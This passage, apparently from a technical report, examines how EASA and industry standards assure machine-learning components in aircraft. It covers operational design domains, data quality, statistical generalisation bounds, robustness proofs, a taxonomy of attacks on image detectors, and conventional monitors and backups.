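SAE International and EUROCAE defend these limits as a cautious way to introduce a new technology. The ceiling at level C keeps uncertainty about machine learning from becoming a major risk to the aircraft. Ruling out learning in service means the model in operation is the one developers tested. A frozen model also fits the existing standards, because the committee can treat it as software, which qualifies if it is correct and otherwise does not.

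The committee defines safety in terms of performance thresholds and acceptable error. A detector that is wrong 2 per cent of the time can therefore count as correct if the requirement is 98 per cent, and the rest of the system has to cope with its mistakes. This is a sensible way to fit a network into existing procedures, but it makes the choice of threshold and test conditions very important.

The ceiling at level C is also a compromise. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, had not agreed on even initial guidance for levels A and B. Nobody has shown that level C is a technical limit. EASA's initial policy for aircraft has the same ceiling, but for air traffic management the committee's draft goes one level higher than EASA does.

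Timing probably played a part in leaving information security and human factors to separate subgroups, though the slides give no explicit reason. EUROCAE's working group approved the security subgroup only in July 2025, after SAE's first ballot on the main text had closed. A military authority that adopted only the industry standard would need other guidance on matters such as deliberate corruption of training data, which EASA's Issue 2 covers.

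The second issue of the standard is meant to add more techniques, such as reinforcement learning. It will probably come after EUROCAE's analysis of reinforcement learning, which is due in June 2027. In its slides, the committee does not promise to cover levels A or B.

### From the concept of operations to the ODD

Aircraft designers have always recorded the conditions in which a system should work, but not in enough detail to choose training data. EASA therefore uses two layers. The operational domain (OD) defines the conditions for the whole system and is part of the concept of operations. The operational design domain (ODD) refines those conditions for a single constituent. These terms can confuse readers who also use automotive standards, because the car industry applies "ODD" to the whole system, which is closer to EASA's OD.

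The concept of operations for PYCASX describes a last resort against collisions in European class C airspace. Both aircraft must carry ADS-B, equipment that broadcasts its aircraft's position, speed and altitude. The aircraft do not coordinate their manoeuvres, and the pilot must judge whether it is safe to follow the system's advice.

Werner and colleagues turned this description into an OD by adapting a format from the car industry. They sorted conditions into scenery, environment and moving objects, gave each a value or range, and marked it as included or excluded. They went through the OD again for each constituent to decide which conditions were relevant. Some needed converting into quantities that the constituent receives. They also considered the sensors' characteristics, drew a diagram of an encounter to look for missing factors, and examined an existing data set.

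The table compares some entries in the OD with the resulting ODD for the network that advises pilots to climb or descend.

| Condition | OD of the whole system | ODD of the vertical constituent |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 10,000 to 66,000 ft for each aircraft | −10,000 to +10,000 ft between the two aircraft |
| Vertical speed | −5,000 to +5,000 ft/min for each aircraft | Same |
| Horizontal airspeed | 0 to 600 knots | Omitted; the horizontal constituent covers it |
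| Time until loss of separation | Not listed | 0 to 60 seconds |
| Own aircraft's climb or descent capability | At least 2,000 ft/min | Same |
| Weather | Adverse conditions excluded | Not listed |
| Satellite positioning | GPS | GPS with no error |
| Pilot | On board or remote | Reaction time of 0 seconds |

The first row shows why the second layer is useful. Two aircraft can collide at any altitude, so the vertical network needs only the difference between their altitudes. The range of that difference follows from other entries. If one aircraft climbs at 5,000 feet per minute while the other descends at the same rate, they close 10,000 feet in 60 seconds. The same reasoning gives the horizontal constituent a maximum distance of about 122,000 feet, for two aircraft approaching head-on at 600 knots each.

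An ODD may also contain conditions with no equivalent in the OD. For a camera, EASA's examples are brightness, contrast and blur from vibration. The ODD's ranges are often narrower than the OD's, since a model may perform well enough in only some of the conditions that the whole system faces. In the other conditions, the rest of the system has to work without the model. Occasionally an ODD range is wider, because training on conditions slightly beyond the OD's limits can improve performance within them.

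The last two rows of the table are simplifications. Werner and colleagues set the GPS error to zero because only uncommon events, such as solar storms, cause large errors. They set the pilot's reaction time to zero to match earlier research, although they recognise that a real system must allow for a delay. A delay matters because, at the maximum closing speed, the aircraft lose more than 800 feet of vertical separation in five seconds. The example shows well how to derive an ODD, but this ODD is not usable in flight.

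### Using the ODD to order data and tests

Developers can use a finished ODD to decide what data to collect and to find gaps in what they have. If they divide the vertical ODD into 20 bands for relative altitude, 10 for the vertical speed of each aircraft and 6 for the time remaining, they get 12,000 combinations and can check whether their data includes examples of each. Adding pilot reaction time in five bands would raise the total to 60,000. The ODD for a camera has to cover light, weather, terrain and much else, so a complete grid soon becomes impossible and developers need other arguments that their data is sufficient.

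The ODD also helps developers choose tests, and EASA asks them to pay attention to several kinds of unusual data. In PYCASX, an edge case might be an intruder that climbs at nearly 5,000 feet per minute. A corner case would combine several extremes, such as two aircraft that approach each other at that rate with only a few seconds left. A reported climb of 9,000 feet per minute would be an outlier, and the constituent would need to recognise that it was outside the ODD. Developers also have to look for mistakes within the permitted ranges, such as a recorded altitude that is wrong by 1,000 feet, because a simple check of the limits would miss them.

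Ranges are not enough, because test results also depend on how often each condition occurs. A network tested mainly on gentle climbs may have a low average error and still perform badly in steep ones. If steep climbs are more common in service, the measured error will then be too low. Werner and colleagues therefore added a column for the distribution of each parameter. They could fill it in only for constants, since the other distributions depend on data that developers have yet to collect. The ODD guides data collection but cannot be completed without the collected data, which is one reason the W-shaped process involves so much repetition.

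### How an ODD can be wrong or incomplete

An ODD can leave out a condition that matters. In the format that Werner and colleagues use, an unlisted condition counts as having no effect on the system, so an oversight looks the same as a deliberate omission. They compare their horizontal ODD with one from the MLEAP project for the same use. The MLEAP version has only six parameters: the time to loss of separation, the two speeds, the distance, and two angles. It does not specify the type of aircraft, so helicopters could enter the data unnoticed. It also sets no minimum turning ability, although the best advice depends on how quickly an aircraft can turn. A monitor that checks only the listed parameters would miss both problems in flight.

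The values can also be wrong. Werner and colleagues criticise the MLEAP version for omitting units, but then give its maximum speeds of 1,200 in feet per minute, which is about 12 knots. The figures make sense only in feet per second, which gives about 710 knots. The PYCASX domain has a similar error. Its concept of operations is limited to European airspace, but its OD allows every latitude and longitude on Earth. This does little harm in a system that works with relative positions. For a system that detects runways from camera images, the same error would mean claiming that it works on landscapes absent from its training data.

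Relationships between parameters are harder to specify correctly than single values. EASA wants the ODD to show where the range of one parameter depends on another. The PYCASX tables give only separate ranges, which together allow an aeroplane to fly at 60,000 feet with no airspeed. Experts can easily rule out that combination, but they will find it much harder to write down how visibility, wind and landing speed vary together at a particular airport.

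EASA's main check is a review by specialists in the aircraft system and in the learned component. They examine whether the parameters, ranges and relationships are correct, complete and consistent with the OD. The review can catch the errors above, but the reviewers may share the designers' assumptions about what matters. The review is weaker still when the relevant conditions are secret or an enemy is trying to change them.

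Some of the same DLR researchers have tried to derive the ODD from data instead. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster et al., 2026) starts with recorded conditions known to belong inside the ODD. One older approach draws the smallest convex shape around such points, like a rubber band around pins. If the valid conditions form a crescent, this shape also encloses the empty space inside the curve.

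Their method instead surrounds each recorded point with a bell-shaped function. The function has the value 1 at the point and falls towards 0 with distance. For any new set of conditions *x*, the method combines the values from all *N* points into a single score:

α(x) = 1 − [1 − α₁(x)] × [1 − α₂(x)] × … × [1 − α_N(x)]

If two points each contribute 0.5 and the rest contribute nothing, the score is 0.75. The conditions count as inside the ODD if the score reaches a threshold. Developers decide how often they will accept excluding valid conditions by mistake, then use held-out data to set the threshold. If a point known to be outside the ODD scores too high, the method shrinks the bell-shaped functions that contribute most until the score is low enough.

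The calculated ODD can follow curved boundaries and relationships that nobody has written down. The same data gives the same ODD whatever the order of the records, which should make it easier for an authority to check. Christensen and colleagues tested the method on artificial problems and one real aviation case. They also proved that, under stated assumptions, the volume of the calculated ODD converges as data accumulates.

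However, the method cannot add a parameter that nobody measured, and it tends to exclude valid conditions that are missing from the records. It also weakens an important check, because developers are supposed to compare their data with the ODD to look for gaps, and they will find very little if they derived the ODD from the same data. Werner and colleagues recommend using existing data to look for parameters that the experts overlooked, but not to define the whole ODD. They also note that EASA has not made clear whether it would accept an ODD derived from data.

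## Data quality and evidence that a model generalises

The operational design domain (ODD) defines the conditions that the data must cover. Developers must then collect the data, train a model on it and show that the model will perform as well in flight as in the laboratory. Under Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, they should provide records showing that the data is good enough, and a numerical limit on how much worse the model could perform on new inputs. That limit holds only if the data meets demanding conditions, so poor data management can invalidate a good test result.

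### What each data step produces

Developers start by writing data quality requirements. EASA adapted its list from ED-76A, a standard for processing aeronautical data such as navigation databases, and wants requirements for every type of data that represents a parameter in the ODD. For an invented runway camera, developers might require images at least 1,920 pixels wide, runway corners marked to within two pixels, a record of the flight each image came from, and no images older than the current runway markings. The table lists this step and the later ones, with the evidence an authority could expect from each.

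| Step | What developers do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Quality requirements | Set limits for accuracy, resolution, origin, age, protection from corruption and labelling | Requirements that specialists have reviewed against the ODD |
| Collection | Choose sources and a sampling method; add altered or synthetic examples where real ones are scarce | A record of where each example came from and why it is there |
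| Labelling | Attach the right answer to each example | Labelling instructions and measured label accuracy |
| Preparation | Clean, convert and scale the data | A log from which someone else can rebuild the data sets from the source |
| Allocation | Divide the data into training, validation and test sets | A check that the test set is independent of the other two |
| Verification | Compare the sets with the requirements and the ODD | Results of reviews and statistical tests |

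Label errors limit what any later test can show. If one test label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect model will appear to fail about 300 times in 300,000 images. People can re-examine those apparent failures and clear the model, but they will miss cases where the model makes the same mistake as the label. EASA allows a manufacturer to contract out the labelling if the manufacturer sets the quality the supplier has to reach.

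Training labels sometimes come from a calculation. In *A Certifiable Machine Learning-Based Pipeline to Predict Fatigue Life of Aircraft Structures*, Ladrón, Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict how many flights a tactical aircraft can make before a crack starts at any of 38 places in its wing. Their reference values come from the conventional engineering method, which adds up the damage from each stress cycle as if the cycles did not affect one another. A network that matched these labels perfectly would reproduce any errors caused by that simplification, so it could still mispredict when a real wing will crack.

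Preparing the data can also introduce errors. Where a value is missing, EASA suggests deleting the record or inserting the average for the data set. If the gap is in a radar track, inserting the average altitude could put the aircraft thousands of feet from its real path. Developers who delete outliers may also remove the rare events that the model most needs to handle, which is why EASA lists the removal of "presupposed outliers" as a possible source of error.

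### Complete data and representative data

A complete data set covers the whole ODD. A representative one also contains each condition about as often as it occurs in service. The guidance understates how much these aims conflict. EASA describes representative data as sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)", but a uniform sample follows the right distribution only if all conditions are equally common.

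Suppose that 1 per cent of landings take place in fog, and that a detector misses the runway in 10 per cent of foggy images and 1 per cent of clear ones. A test set with equal numbers of each gives an error rate of 5.5 per cent. One that matches service gives about 1.1 per cent, which is the figure the safety assessment needs, but it contains so little fog that developers may not notice the problem. They can get both results by testing each condition thoroughly and then weighting the error rates:

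overall error = (share of fog × error in fog) + (share of clear weather × error in clear weather)

A civil developer can take the weights from weather and traffic records, but a military developer will often have no comparable records for a war.

Developers can check completeness with a grid when there are only a few measurable parameters, as in the collision avoidance example. Images need other methods. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the data varies most, so developers can plot the examples in two or three dimensions and look for empty patches, which may mean that data is missing. Entropy measures can pick out unusually complex regions that probably need more examples. To check representativeness, developers can use standard statistical tests to compare the distribution of a quantity such as altitude or brightness with the expected one. EASA wants developers to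 set the criteria before choosing a test, so that they don't pick one that their data happens to pass.

It also suggests comparing the training and test sets with each other, which can reveal a careless split but not a condition missing from both.

In *MLEAP* (2024), the executive summary of the EU-funded research project on approving machine learning, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues report trials of such methods. The team tried them first on small practice data sets, then on larger familiar ones, and finally on three aviation tasks. The first task was to transcribe air traffic controllers' spoken instructions in several accents, with a target of no more than 10 per cent of words wrong. The second was to find dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft. In the third, networks replaced the lookup tables of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for drones. The team also reviewed more than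 80 publications and tools and identified over 15 factors that affect completeness and representativeness.

The results were useful but modest. Most of the tools were originally designed for other purposes, and none could isolate even a few of the 15 factors. The methods gave no helpful results on numerical representations of speech. Galibert and colleagues conclude that no single method is enough and all need careful expert interpretation. They recommend using the ODD to specify the data in advance and the trained model's mistakes to improve the data afterwards. This is sensible engineering, but it doesn't give an authority a score above which a data set is complete, and two competent reviewers could disagree about whether the same set of images is complete.

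### The generalisation gap

EASA defines the generalisation gap as the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error in operation:

gap = |E_out − E_in|

Here E_in is the training error, which developers can measure, and E_out is the operational error, which they can only estimate. EASA asks them to propose a limit on the gap and then verify it with the test set. The limit takes the form

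P(gap < ε) > 1 − δ

where ε is the gap they will tolerate and δ is the chance that the statement is false. That chance refers to the luck of the draw in collecting data. With δ at 1 per cent, at most one in a hundred data sets would mislead a developer who followed the procedure correctly.

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) defines a frozen network's failure probability as the total probability of meeting an input that it gets wrong. The network always returns the same answer for the same input, so its failure rate depends on which inputs it meets. The same network therefore has different failure rates in different places, and an enemy who learns which inputs produce wrong answers can make those inputs common.

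The simplest way to limit the operational error is to use the test set alone. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, gives

P(|test error − true error| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

for *n* test samples. To know the error rate to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, developers set ε to 0.01 and the right-hand side to 0.01, which gives

n = ln(200) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 26,500

A detector that misses 2 per cent of runways in a test of 26,500 images has a true miss rate of between 1 and 3 per cent. This range does not depend on the size or design of the network. The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, that they come from the same distribution as the inputs in service, and that developers fixed the model before testing it. It also applies only to the average error rate across all conditions. If fog makes up 1 per cent of the images, the error rate in fog is based on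 only 265 images, and developers know it only to within 10 percentage points.

The last of the three assumptions is easy to break. Cima and colleagues accept that developers may evaluate several models on one test set but warn that developers must control this carefully. Developers who choose the best of 100 models this way need about 49,500 samples for the same guarantee, and that number is enough only if they fixed all 100 models before seeing any results. If they instead study the failures, add images taken at dusk and retrain, the new model has in effect learned from the test set. EASA notes that they may then need a new one.

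### How many samples a low failure rate needs

Hoeffding's inequality requires far more samples than necessary when failures are rare, because it allows for the most variable case, in which a model is wrong half the time. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 this way would take about 15 billion samples. A test without any failures needs far fewer. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 per cent gives *n* ≈ 3/p, the number of failure-free samples needed to support a rate below *p* with 95 per cent confidence.

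The table converts this into years of flying, assuming that each flight hour provides one independent sample. The civil fleet has 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year, as in Rushby's derivation of the 10⁻⁹ target. The military fleet is an invented example with 50 aircraft that each fly 300 hours a year.

| Failure rate to show | Failure-free samples | Civil fleet | Military fleet |
|---|---|---|---|
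| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1 year | 20 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 100 years | 2,000 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 10,000 years | 200,000 years |

These rates match the hourly targets for major, hazardous and catastrophic conditions. A single failure during the first test would raise the number of samples required from 300,000 to about 470,000. Testing alone might therefore support a learned component at DAL C, for a manufacturer with a large fleet or a very good simulator, but is unlikely to do so at DAL B. A design can meet a stricter target if other equipment catches the model's mistakes, because the model can then be held to a less demanding target.

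Developers also have to define what counts as one sample. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If the model misreads 1 image in 100,000, it makes about one mistake an hour, so reading 300,000 images correctly is not evidence of a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per flight hour.

### Bounds based on the model's complexity

A large test set uses up data that developers would rather train on. Statistical learning theory can instead use the training data and the model's complexity to bound the gap between the model's error on that data and its error on new data. Training error alone is too optimistic because training adjusts the weights to fit those examples, and a low training error is weaker evidence of generalisation when the model is more complex.

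The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, measures that freedom. It is the largest number of points that a family of models can separate into two classes in every possible way. Straight lines on a sheet of paper can do this for three suitably placed points but not for any four, so their VC dimension is 3. EASA gives this bound for a family with dimension *d* and *n* training samples:

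gap < √{[d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n}

For common networks, *d* grows at least in proportion to the number of weights. For a very small network with a *d* of 10,000, trained on a million independent images, the bound on the gap between training error and true error is 0.23 when δ is 0.01. A model with a training error of 1 per cent could therefore have a true error of 24 per cent. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take about 1.2 billion images, whereas the test-set method would need 26,500. The bound is so loose because it covers every model in the family and every possible distribution of inputs.

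PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC is short for "probably approximately correct") take account of what training did. Before they see the training data, developers choose a probability distribution *P* over possible weights. After training, they describe the result by a second distribution, *Q*, usually centred on the trained weights. The bound depends on how far *Q* has moved from *P*, a distance that statisticians write as KL(Q‖P). In one common form, it is

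true error ≤ training error + √{[KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)] / (2n)}

With a million samples and a distance of 5,000, the second term is about 0.05. This is much better than the VC result, but whether a real network stays within that distance depends on the task and the choice of *P*. The bound also assumes independent samples from the operating distribution. In its usual form, it applies to the average error of networks drawn at random from *Q*, so developers need a further argument to apply it to the single frozen network that an aircraft carries.

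EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, these limits are often too loose to use without an unreasonable amount of training data. For now, it points applicants to test-set bounds. This difficulty is also one of its reasons for restricting unsupervised learning to DAL D. Galibert and colleagues got precise bounds for moderately sized networks on the aviation tasks, but their results for deep networks were inconclusive. They also warn that some measures based on the size of a network's weights correlate negatively with generalisation, so a developer who used them to choose between two models could pick the worse one.

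### Why a long flight contains few samples

All the calculations so far assume independent samples, which flights rarely provide. A camera that takes 30 images a second records 1,800 during a one-minute approach. After 100 approaches, the developers have 180,000 images, nearly seven times the 26,500 in the earlier example. But if low sun hides the runway in one image, it will probably hide the runway in the next, so errors occur in clusters.

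Survey statisticians use a formula for this:

effective samples = n / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here *m* is the number of images per approach, and ρ is the correlation between errors in the same approach, from 0 for unrelated errors to 1 for identical ones. The 180,000 images are equivalent to about 1,000 independent ones if ρ is 0.1, and to 100 if ρ is 1.

A safer method is to count each approach as one sample. Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent quantities between 0 and 1, so developers can use the share of images the model gets wrong in each approach, but they then need 26,500 approaches. Even these may not be independent, because they may share a camera, pilots or season, and a test at ten airports gives little information about an eleventh.

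The same problem affects the division into data sets. For safety-related applications, EASA says that the test set should have "no common data point" with the training and validation sets, though it might tolerate some overlap where little is at stake. Read literally, the rule would allow a developer to train on the odd-numbered frames of a video and test on the even-numbered ones. The test set would then contain near-copies of the training images, and the measured gap between training and test performance would be close to zero. Dividing the data by flight, or better by airport, prevents this. A military authority that adopted the rule could easily add that requirement.

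EASA also prefers real data for the test set, with synthetic data to fill in conditions such as the edge of the flight envelope. It makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate an existing calculation. Developers can test these entirely on data from a high-fidelity model, so they can draw as many independent samples as they like.

Ladrón and colleagues predict the average damage per flight over missions of 800 to 13,000 flights, assuming that the flights are independent and identically distributed. This seems reasonable for a transport unit with regular routes. But if a squadron switches to low-level flying halfway through, gusts and manoeuvres will load the wings differently, and more data from earlier flights will not correct the prediction.

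### Trying the objectives on a magnetic field

*On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components*, a study from the Toulouse research institute ANITI, tested whether developers can meet EASA's requirements on a task the researchers call relatively simple. They built a neural network to imitate the International Geomagnetic Reference Field, a standard mathematical model of the strength and direction of the Earth's magnetic field at a given position and date. This is a regression task, meaning the network outputs a number rather than a category.

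The chosen example makes good data easy to obtain. The reference model can supply the right answer for any place and date, so developers have plenty of data and no human labelling to check. The inputs are few and have well-defined ranges. Developers can also use a random number generator to draw independent samples, which they could not get from a camera. Any remaining difficulty is therefore more likely to come from the guidance or the underlying science than from poor data.

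The researchers nevertheless found ambiguous definitions, prohibitive amounts of computation and, for now, very limited theoretical guarantees. They support the effort to structure certification but remain cautious about the general recommendations for designing trustworthy components.

Some passages in Issue 2 make these complaints plausible. In one objective, EASA treats variance as a property of a family of models, roughly how much the result changes when developers retrain on different data. In the next step, it measures the variance of a selected model as the statistical variance of its training error. One model on one data set has a single average training error, so EASA could mean variation between examples or between repeated trainings, and two applicants could report different quantities under the same name.

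Much of the effort goes into training the model repeatedly. EASA asks for evidence that training is reproducible and stable when developers replace data points, add noise, introduce labelling errors or start from different random weights. If developers tested each of these four changes with 25 training runs, and each run took a day, they would need 100 days of computing for one version of the model. They would have to repeat the runs after any redesign.

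A bound on the average error is a weak guarantee for a function like this one. Compass direction changes quickly near the magnetic poles, so the error there could be large even if the worldwide average is small. A navigator needs a limit on the worst error at any point.

MLEAP addresses some of these complaints better than others. Galibert and colleagues clarified their terms and compared EASA's usage with international standards, which helps with the definitions, though an applicant still has to comply with EASA's own text. Their precise bounds for moderately sized networks are progress on guarantees, and are probably most useful for small surrogates like the magnetic field model. For deep networks, they recommend combining several kinds of evidence, including hypothesis tests, simulated scenarios and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction uses spare labelled examples to give each output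 a range that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 95 per cent of the time. Its usual form requires the spare examples to resemble operational data, so the sampling problem remains.

More kinds of evidence mean more work, so the project does little to reduce the computing needed. It offers a development pipeline with a checklist, which should help applicants avoid common mistakes such as a bad data split or an unsuitable performance measure. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the announcement of the final report, said the findings would support both the agency's rulemaking and its part in the industry committee. The project describes its work on data methods as neither prescriptive nor exhaustive. A military authority can use it as a catalogue of methods and their limits, but would have to write its own acceptance criteria.

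### From an error rate to a safety target

Even if a developer establishes an error rate, someone still has to decide whether it is low enough. Galibert and colleagues raise this problem with their damage detector, which had a target of 95 per cent accuracy. The other 5 per cent might be shallow dents that an inspector can safely leave until later, or lightning strikes on one important part. Accuracy can also mislead when damage is rare. If only one photograph in a hundred contains damage, a program that always reports a clean aircraft is 99 per cent accurate while detecting no damage.

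EASA requires developers to feed test results back into the safety assessment. Pai, who works for the contractor KBR at NASA's Ames Research Center, argues that current guidance does not explain how to derive a model's performance requirements from a safety target. He proposes a method and applies it to a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a restricted area. A network searches images from a forward camera for "No Entry" signs, and a conventional program confirms a sign once enough images contain it.

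The pilot's own lookout is the main protection, so the safety assessment classes the loss of the warning as minor, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. A fault tree allows the component to miss a sign on 4 in 10,000 flights. An average flight passes two signs, so Pai halves this to a target of 2 in 10,000 signs.

The component gets 12 images to find a sign. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction and another 20 while braking. If the camera has to pick up the sign from 85 metres, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, for those images. From the safety target and the 12 images, Pai derives how many detections are needed to confirm a sign and the acceptable chance of missing it in a single image. He links that chance directly to how well the model generalises.

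A simple calculation, separate from Pai's, shows how much the permitted miss rate depends on the confirmation rule. It assumes that the network's misses are independent from one image to the next. If one detection is enough, the network can miss the sign in 49 per cent of images and still meet the target, because the chance of missing it in all 12 images is about 2 in 10,000. If the program requires six detections, the limit falls to about 12 per cent. However, the stricter rule nearly eliminates false warnings. If one detection is enough and the network makes false detections in 1 per cent of images, about 11 per cent of 12-image sequences without a sign would set off an alert.

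Even a network that misses one sign in eight images would almost meet the requirement here. The method does not depend on the civil scale of injuries and crew workload, so a military authority could start with a limit on lost missions and derive the model's requirement from it in the same way.

But 12 images from 1.2 seconds of taxiing are far from independent. If dirt or glare hides the sign in all of them, the extra images don't reduce the risk of missing it, and the acceptable miss rate per image falls from 12 per cent to 0.02 per cent. The actual limit is somewhere between the two, and developers can find it only by testing whole encounters with signs. To show directly, with 95 per cent confidence, that the miss rate per encounter is below 2 in 10,000, they would need about 15,000 independent encounters without a miss.

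## Robustness, run-time protection and installation on the aircraft

Developers have to check how a model's output changes under disturbances such as dirt or glare in its images, because an average error rate does not show this. They also have to design the rest of the aircraft to cope with the model's mistakes. Finally, they have to move the model from the computer that trained it to one on the aircraft, which can change its behaviour.

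### Testing and proving robustness

In Issue 2 of its concept paper, EASA asks for evidence from two kinds of test. Stability tests cover ordinary fluctuations in the input, such as sensor noise, across the whole operational design domain (ODD). Robustness tests cover adverse conditions such as snow and fog, inputs from outside the ODD, and "adversarial" inputs that may disrupt the model even though the requirements don't include them.

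Mathematical proofs usually concern a narrower property, local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if

f(x′) = f(x) whenever |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here i indexes the numbers in the input, and ε is the largest disturbance allowed in each. For a camera image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, an ε of 2 means that every pixel may become up to two levels lighter or darker, in any combination, without changing the answer. If the model's output is a number, such as a distance, the rule instead limits how much that number may change.

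A full-size image has about two million pixels, so developers cannot test every combination of pixel values. Testing with random noise is a weak substitute, because the most harmful disturbance usually changes many pixels in a coordinated pattern. An optimisation program can search for that pattern, and EASA suggests this as a way to imitate an attacker. If the program finds an input that changes the model's answer, the model is not locally robust at that point, and developers can add the input to the training data. If it finds none, the model may still not be robust there.

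Interval bound propagation can sometimes settle it. Engineers replace each input with a range and calculate the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. Take a toy network with inputs a and b:

h₁ = max(0, a − b), h₂ = max(0, a + b), output = h₁ + h₂

If a is between 0.9 and 1.1 and b is between 0.4 and 0.6, then h₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7 and h₂ is between 1.3 and 1.7, so the output must be between 1.6 and 2.4. This proves that the output stays above 1.5, but not that it stays above 1.7. The output does stay above 1.7, because b cancels out and leaves 2a, which is at least 1.8. The method cannot show this because it treats h₁ and h₂ as unrelated, and in a deep network the ranges usually get looser with every layer.

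Exact methods avoid the looseness by treating each unit's zero and active cases separately. A network with 300 such units has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of these cases, or about 10⁹⁰. A good solver rules out most of them early, but the computation required still grows exponentially with the size of the network. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reviews what these tools have achieved. The Reluplex solver proved ten properties of early networks for ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for drones. In a later comparison, no tool could both settle every question and handle large networks. EASA calls formal methods promising but says they seem limited to "local evaluations".

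Even a successful proof covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so 10,000 proofs still leave the space between those neighbourhoods unchecked. If the model gives the wrong answer at the centre, the proof shows only that it gives the same wrong answer nearby. Small values of ε also represent real disturbances poorly. Fog can change a pixel by 100 levels, and a camera movement that a person would hardly notice can do the same along every sharp edge. No useful classifier can be locally robust everywhere, because its answer has to change somewhere between "runway" and "no runway".

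### Natural disturbance and deliberate attack

Engineers can estimate how often natural disturbances occur. If one approach in 200 faces a low sun and the detector fails on a tenth of those, glare causes a failure on one approach in 2,000, and the safety assessment can use that figure. An attacker looks for an input that makes the detector fail and then uses it every time, so an average failure rate cannot measure the risk of an attack.

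EASA deals with attacks mainly under information security. Applicants must identify the risks specific to machine learning, document how they will reduce them, and verify that the protection works. The guidance lists four kinds of attack, illustrated here with invented examples for a runway detector.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Finds small changes to the input that greatly change the output | Paints a pattern beside the runway that makes the detector miss it |
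| Poisoning | Alters the data used in development | Adds images that teach the model to ignore any runway with a certain mark |
| Oracle | Studies the outputs for chosen inputs, often to prepare another attack | Runs thousands of images through a captured detector |
| Denial of service | Supplies malformed inputs, or ones that take unusually long to process | Displays a pattern that slows the detector until its answers arrive too late |

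EASA mentions STRIP as a defence against poisoning. This technique blends an input with other images and checks whether the answer stays the same when it should vary. For other protection, EASA refers applicants to a list of controls from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It accepts that no measure has proved effective in all cases, and that protection may weaken faster than it does in conventional avionics. It therefore wants designers to make systems that fail safely under unforeseen attacks.

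The guidance is a reasonable checklist but a weak basis for military use. It does not specify how much knowledge to assume an attacker has or how thoroughly a test should search for successful attacks, so two applicants could run very different tests and both comply. EASA asks for adversarial tests of the trained model but does not list them among the robustness tests for the installed version. The aviation security rules it builds on are concerned with "intentional unauthorised electronic interaction", such as hacking, whereas a painted decoy reaches the model through the camera lens without any electronic intrusion. EASA's evasion category covers such decoys, but a military authority would have to write most of the test method itself.

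### Monitors and conventional backups

Since neither tests nor proofs can cover every input, designers can add equipment that detects problems and takes over from the model. EASA expects applicants to monitor whether inputs are inside the ODD. This is fairly simple for a collision avoidance network with a few numerical inputs, each with a permitted range. For a camera, a range check on each pixel is useless, so EASA suggests a program that detects images unlike the training data.

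A detector for unusual inputs may itself need machine learning. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which fixed rules check the ranges of the inputs and a separate learned model looks for unusual combinations. The learned model uses unsupervised learning, which the first issue of ED-324/ARP6983 does not cover, so the developers could not use the standard to certify that model.

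Other monitors check the output. A conventional program could compare the runway position from the camera with one calculated from satellite navigation and a map. If the two disagree by too much, it would disconnect the network and switch to a conventional backup. The benefit depends on a simple product:

P(undetected error) = P(model is wrong) × P(monitor misses it, given that the model is wrong)

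If the limit is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, the target for a hazardous failure, and the monitor misses one model error in 1,000, the model's own error rate can be as high as 10⁻⁴ per hour. Demonstrating that rate with 95 per cent confidence takes about 30,000 flight hours without a model error, compared with 30 million if there were no monitor.

The saving in test time can easily disappear. If the same fog affects both the model and the monitor, and the monitor misses one error in ten, the model needs an error rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour and the test takes 3 million hours. Developers also have to show how well the monitor catches the model's actual mistakes. To support a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 by testing alone, they would need the monitor to catch every one of about 3,000 model errors. At one error every 10,000 hours, collecting those errors takes 30 million hours, the same amount of testing the monitor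 was supposed to avoid.

A strong reason to keep monitors simple and conventional is that engineers can trace a rule such as "never descend below the safe altitude" to its requirement and verify it in the usual way, whatever mistakes the network makes. EASA therefore wants the backup to be sufficiently independent of the learned constituent. It also suggests that designers who rely on duplicated items check that the items' errors are uncorrelated.

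Developers could also assign the higher DAL to a conventional monitor and a lower one to the model. EASA does not allow this if the monitor is part of the same constituent as the model, because it bans lowering levels inside a constituent. It lets separate constituents in one system have different levels, but its position on a conventional monitor outside the constituent is unclear, as it is for the correcting table in PYCASX.

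EASA allows extra protection, such as a backup, to make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety or security assessment. A military programme following these rules would still have to analyse attacks even if the aircraft had a monitor, and would have to check whether the monitor itself survives them. For example, the satellite-based check above stops working when an enemy jams the signal, which is probably when the crew most needs the camera.

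### A safety net made of known errors

The August 2026 study by Christensen and colleagues uses "safety net" differently, to mean a neural network combined with a table of its known mistakes. They tested the idea on HCAS, which gives turning advice, and VCAS, which gives climbing or descending advice. Both are simplified open-source versions of ACAS X, and each starts with a table of correct advice for a grid of situations.

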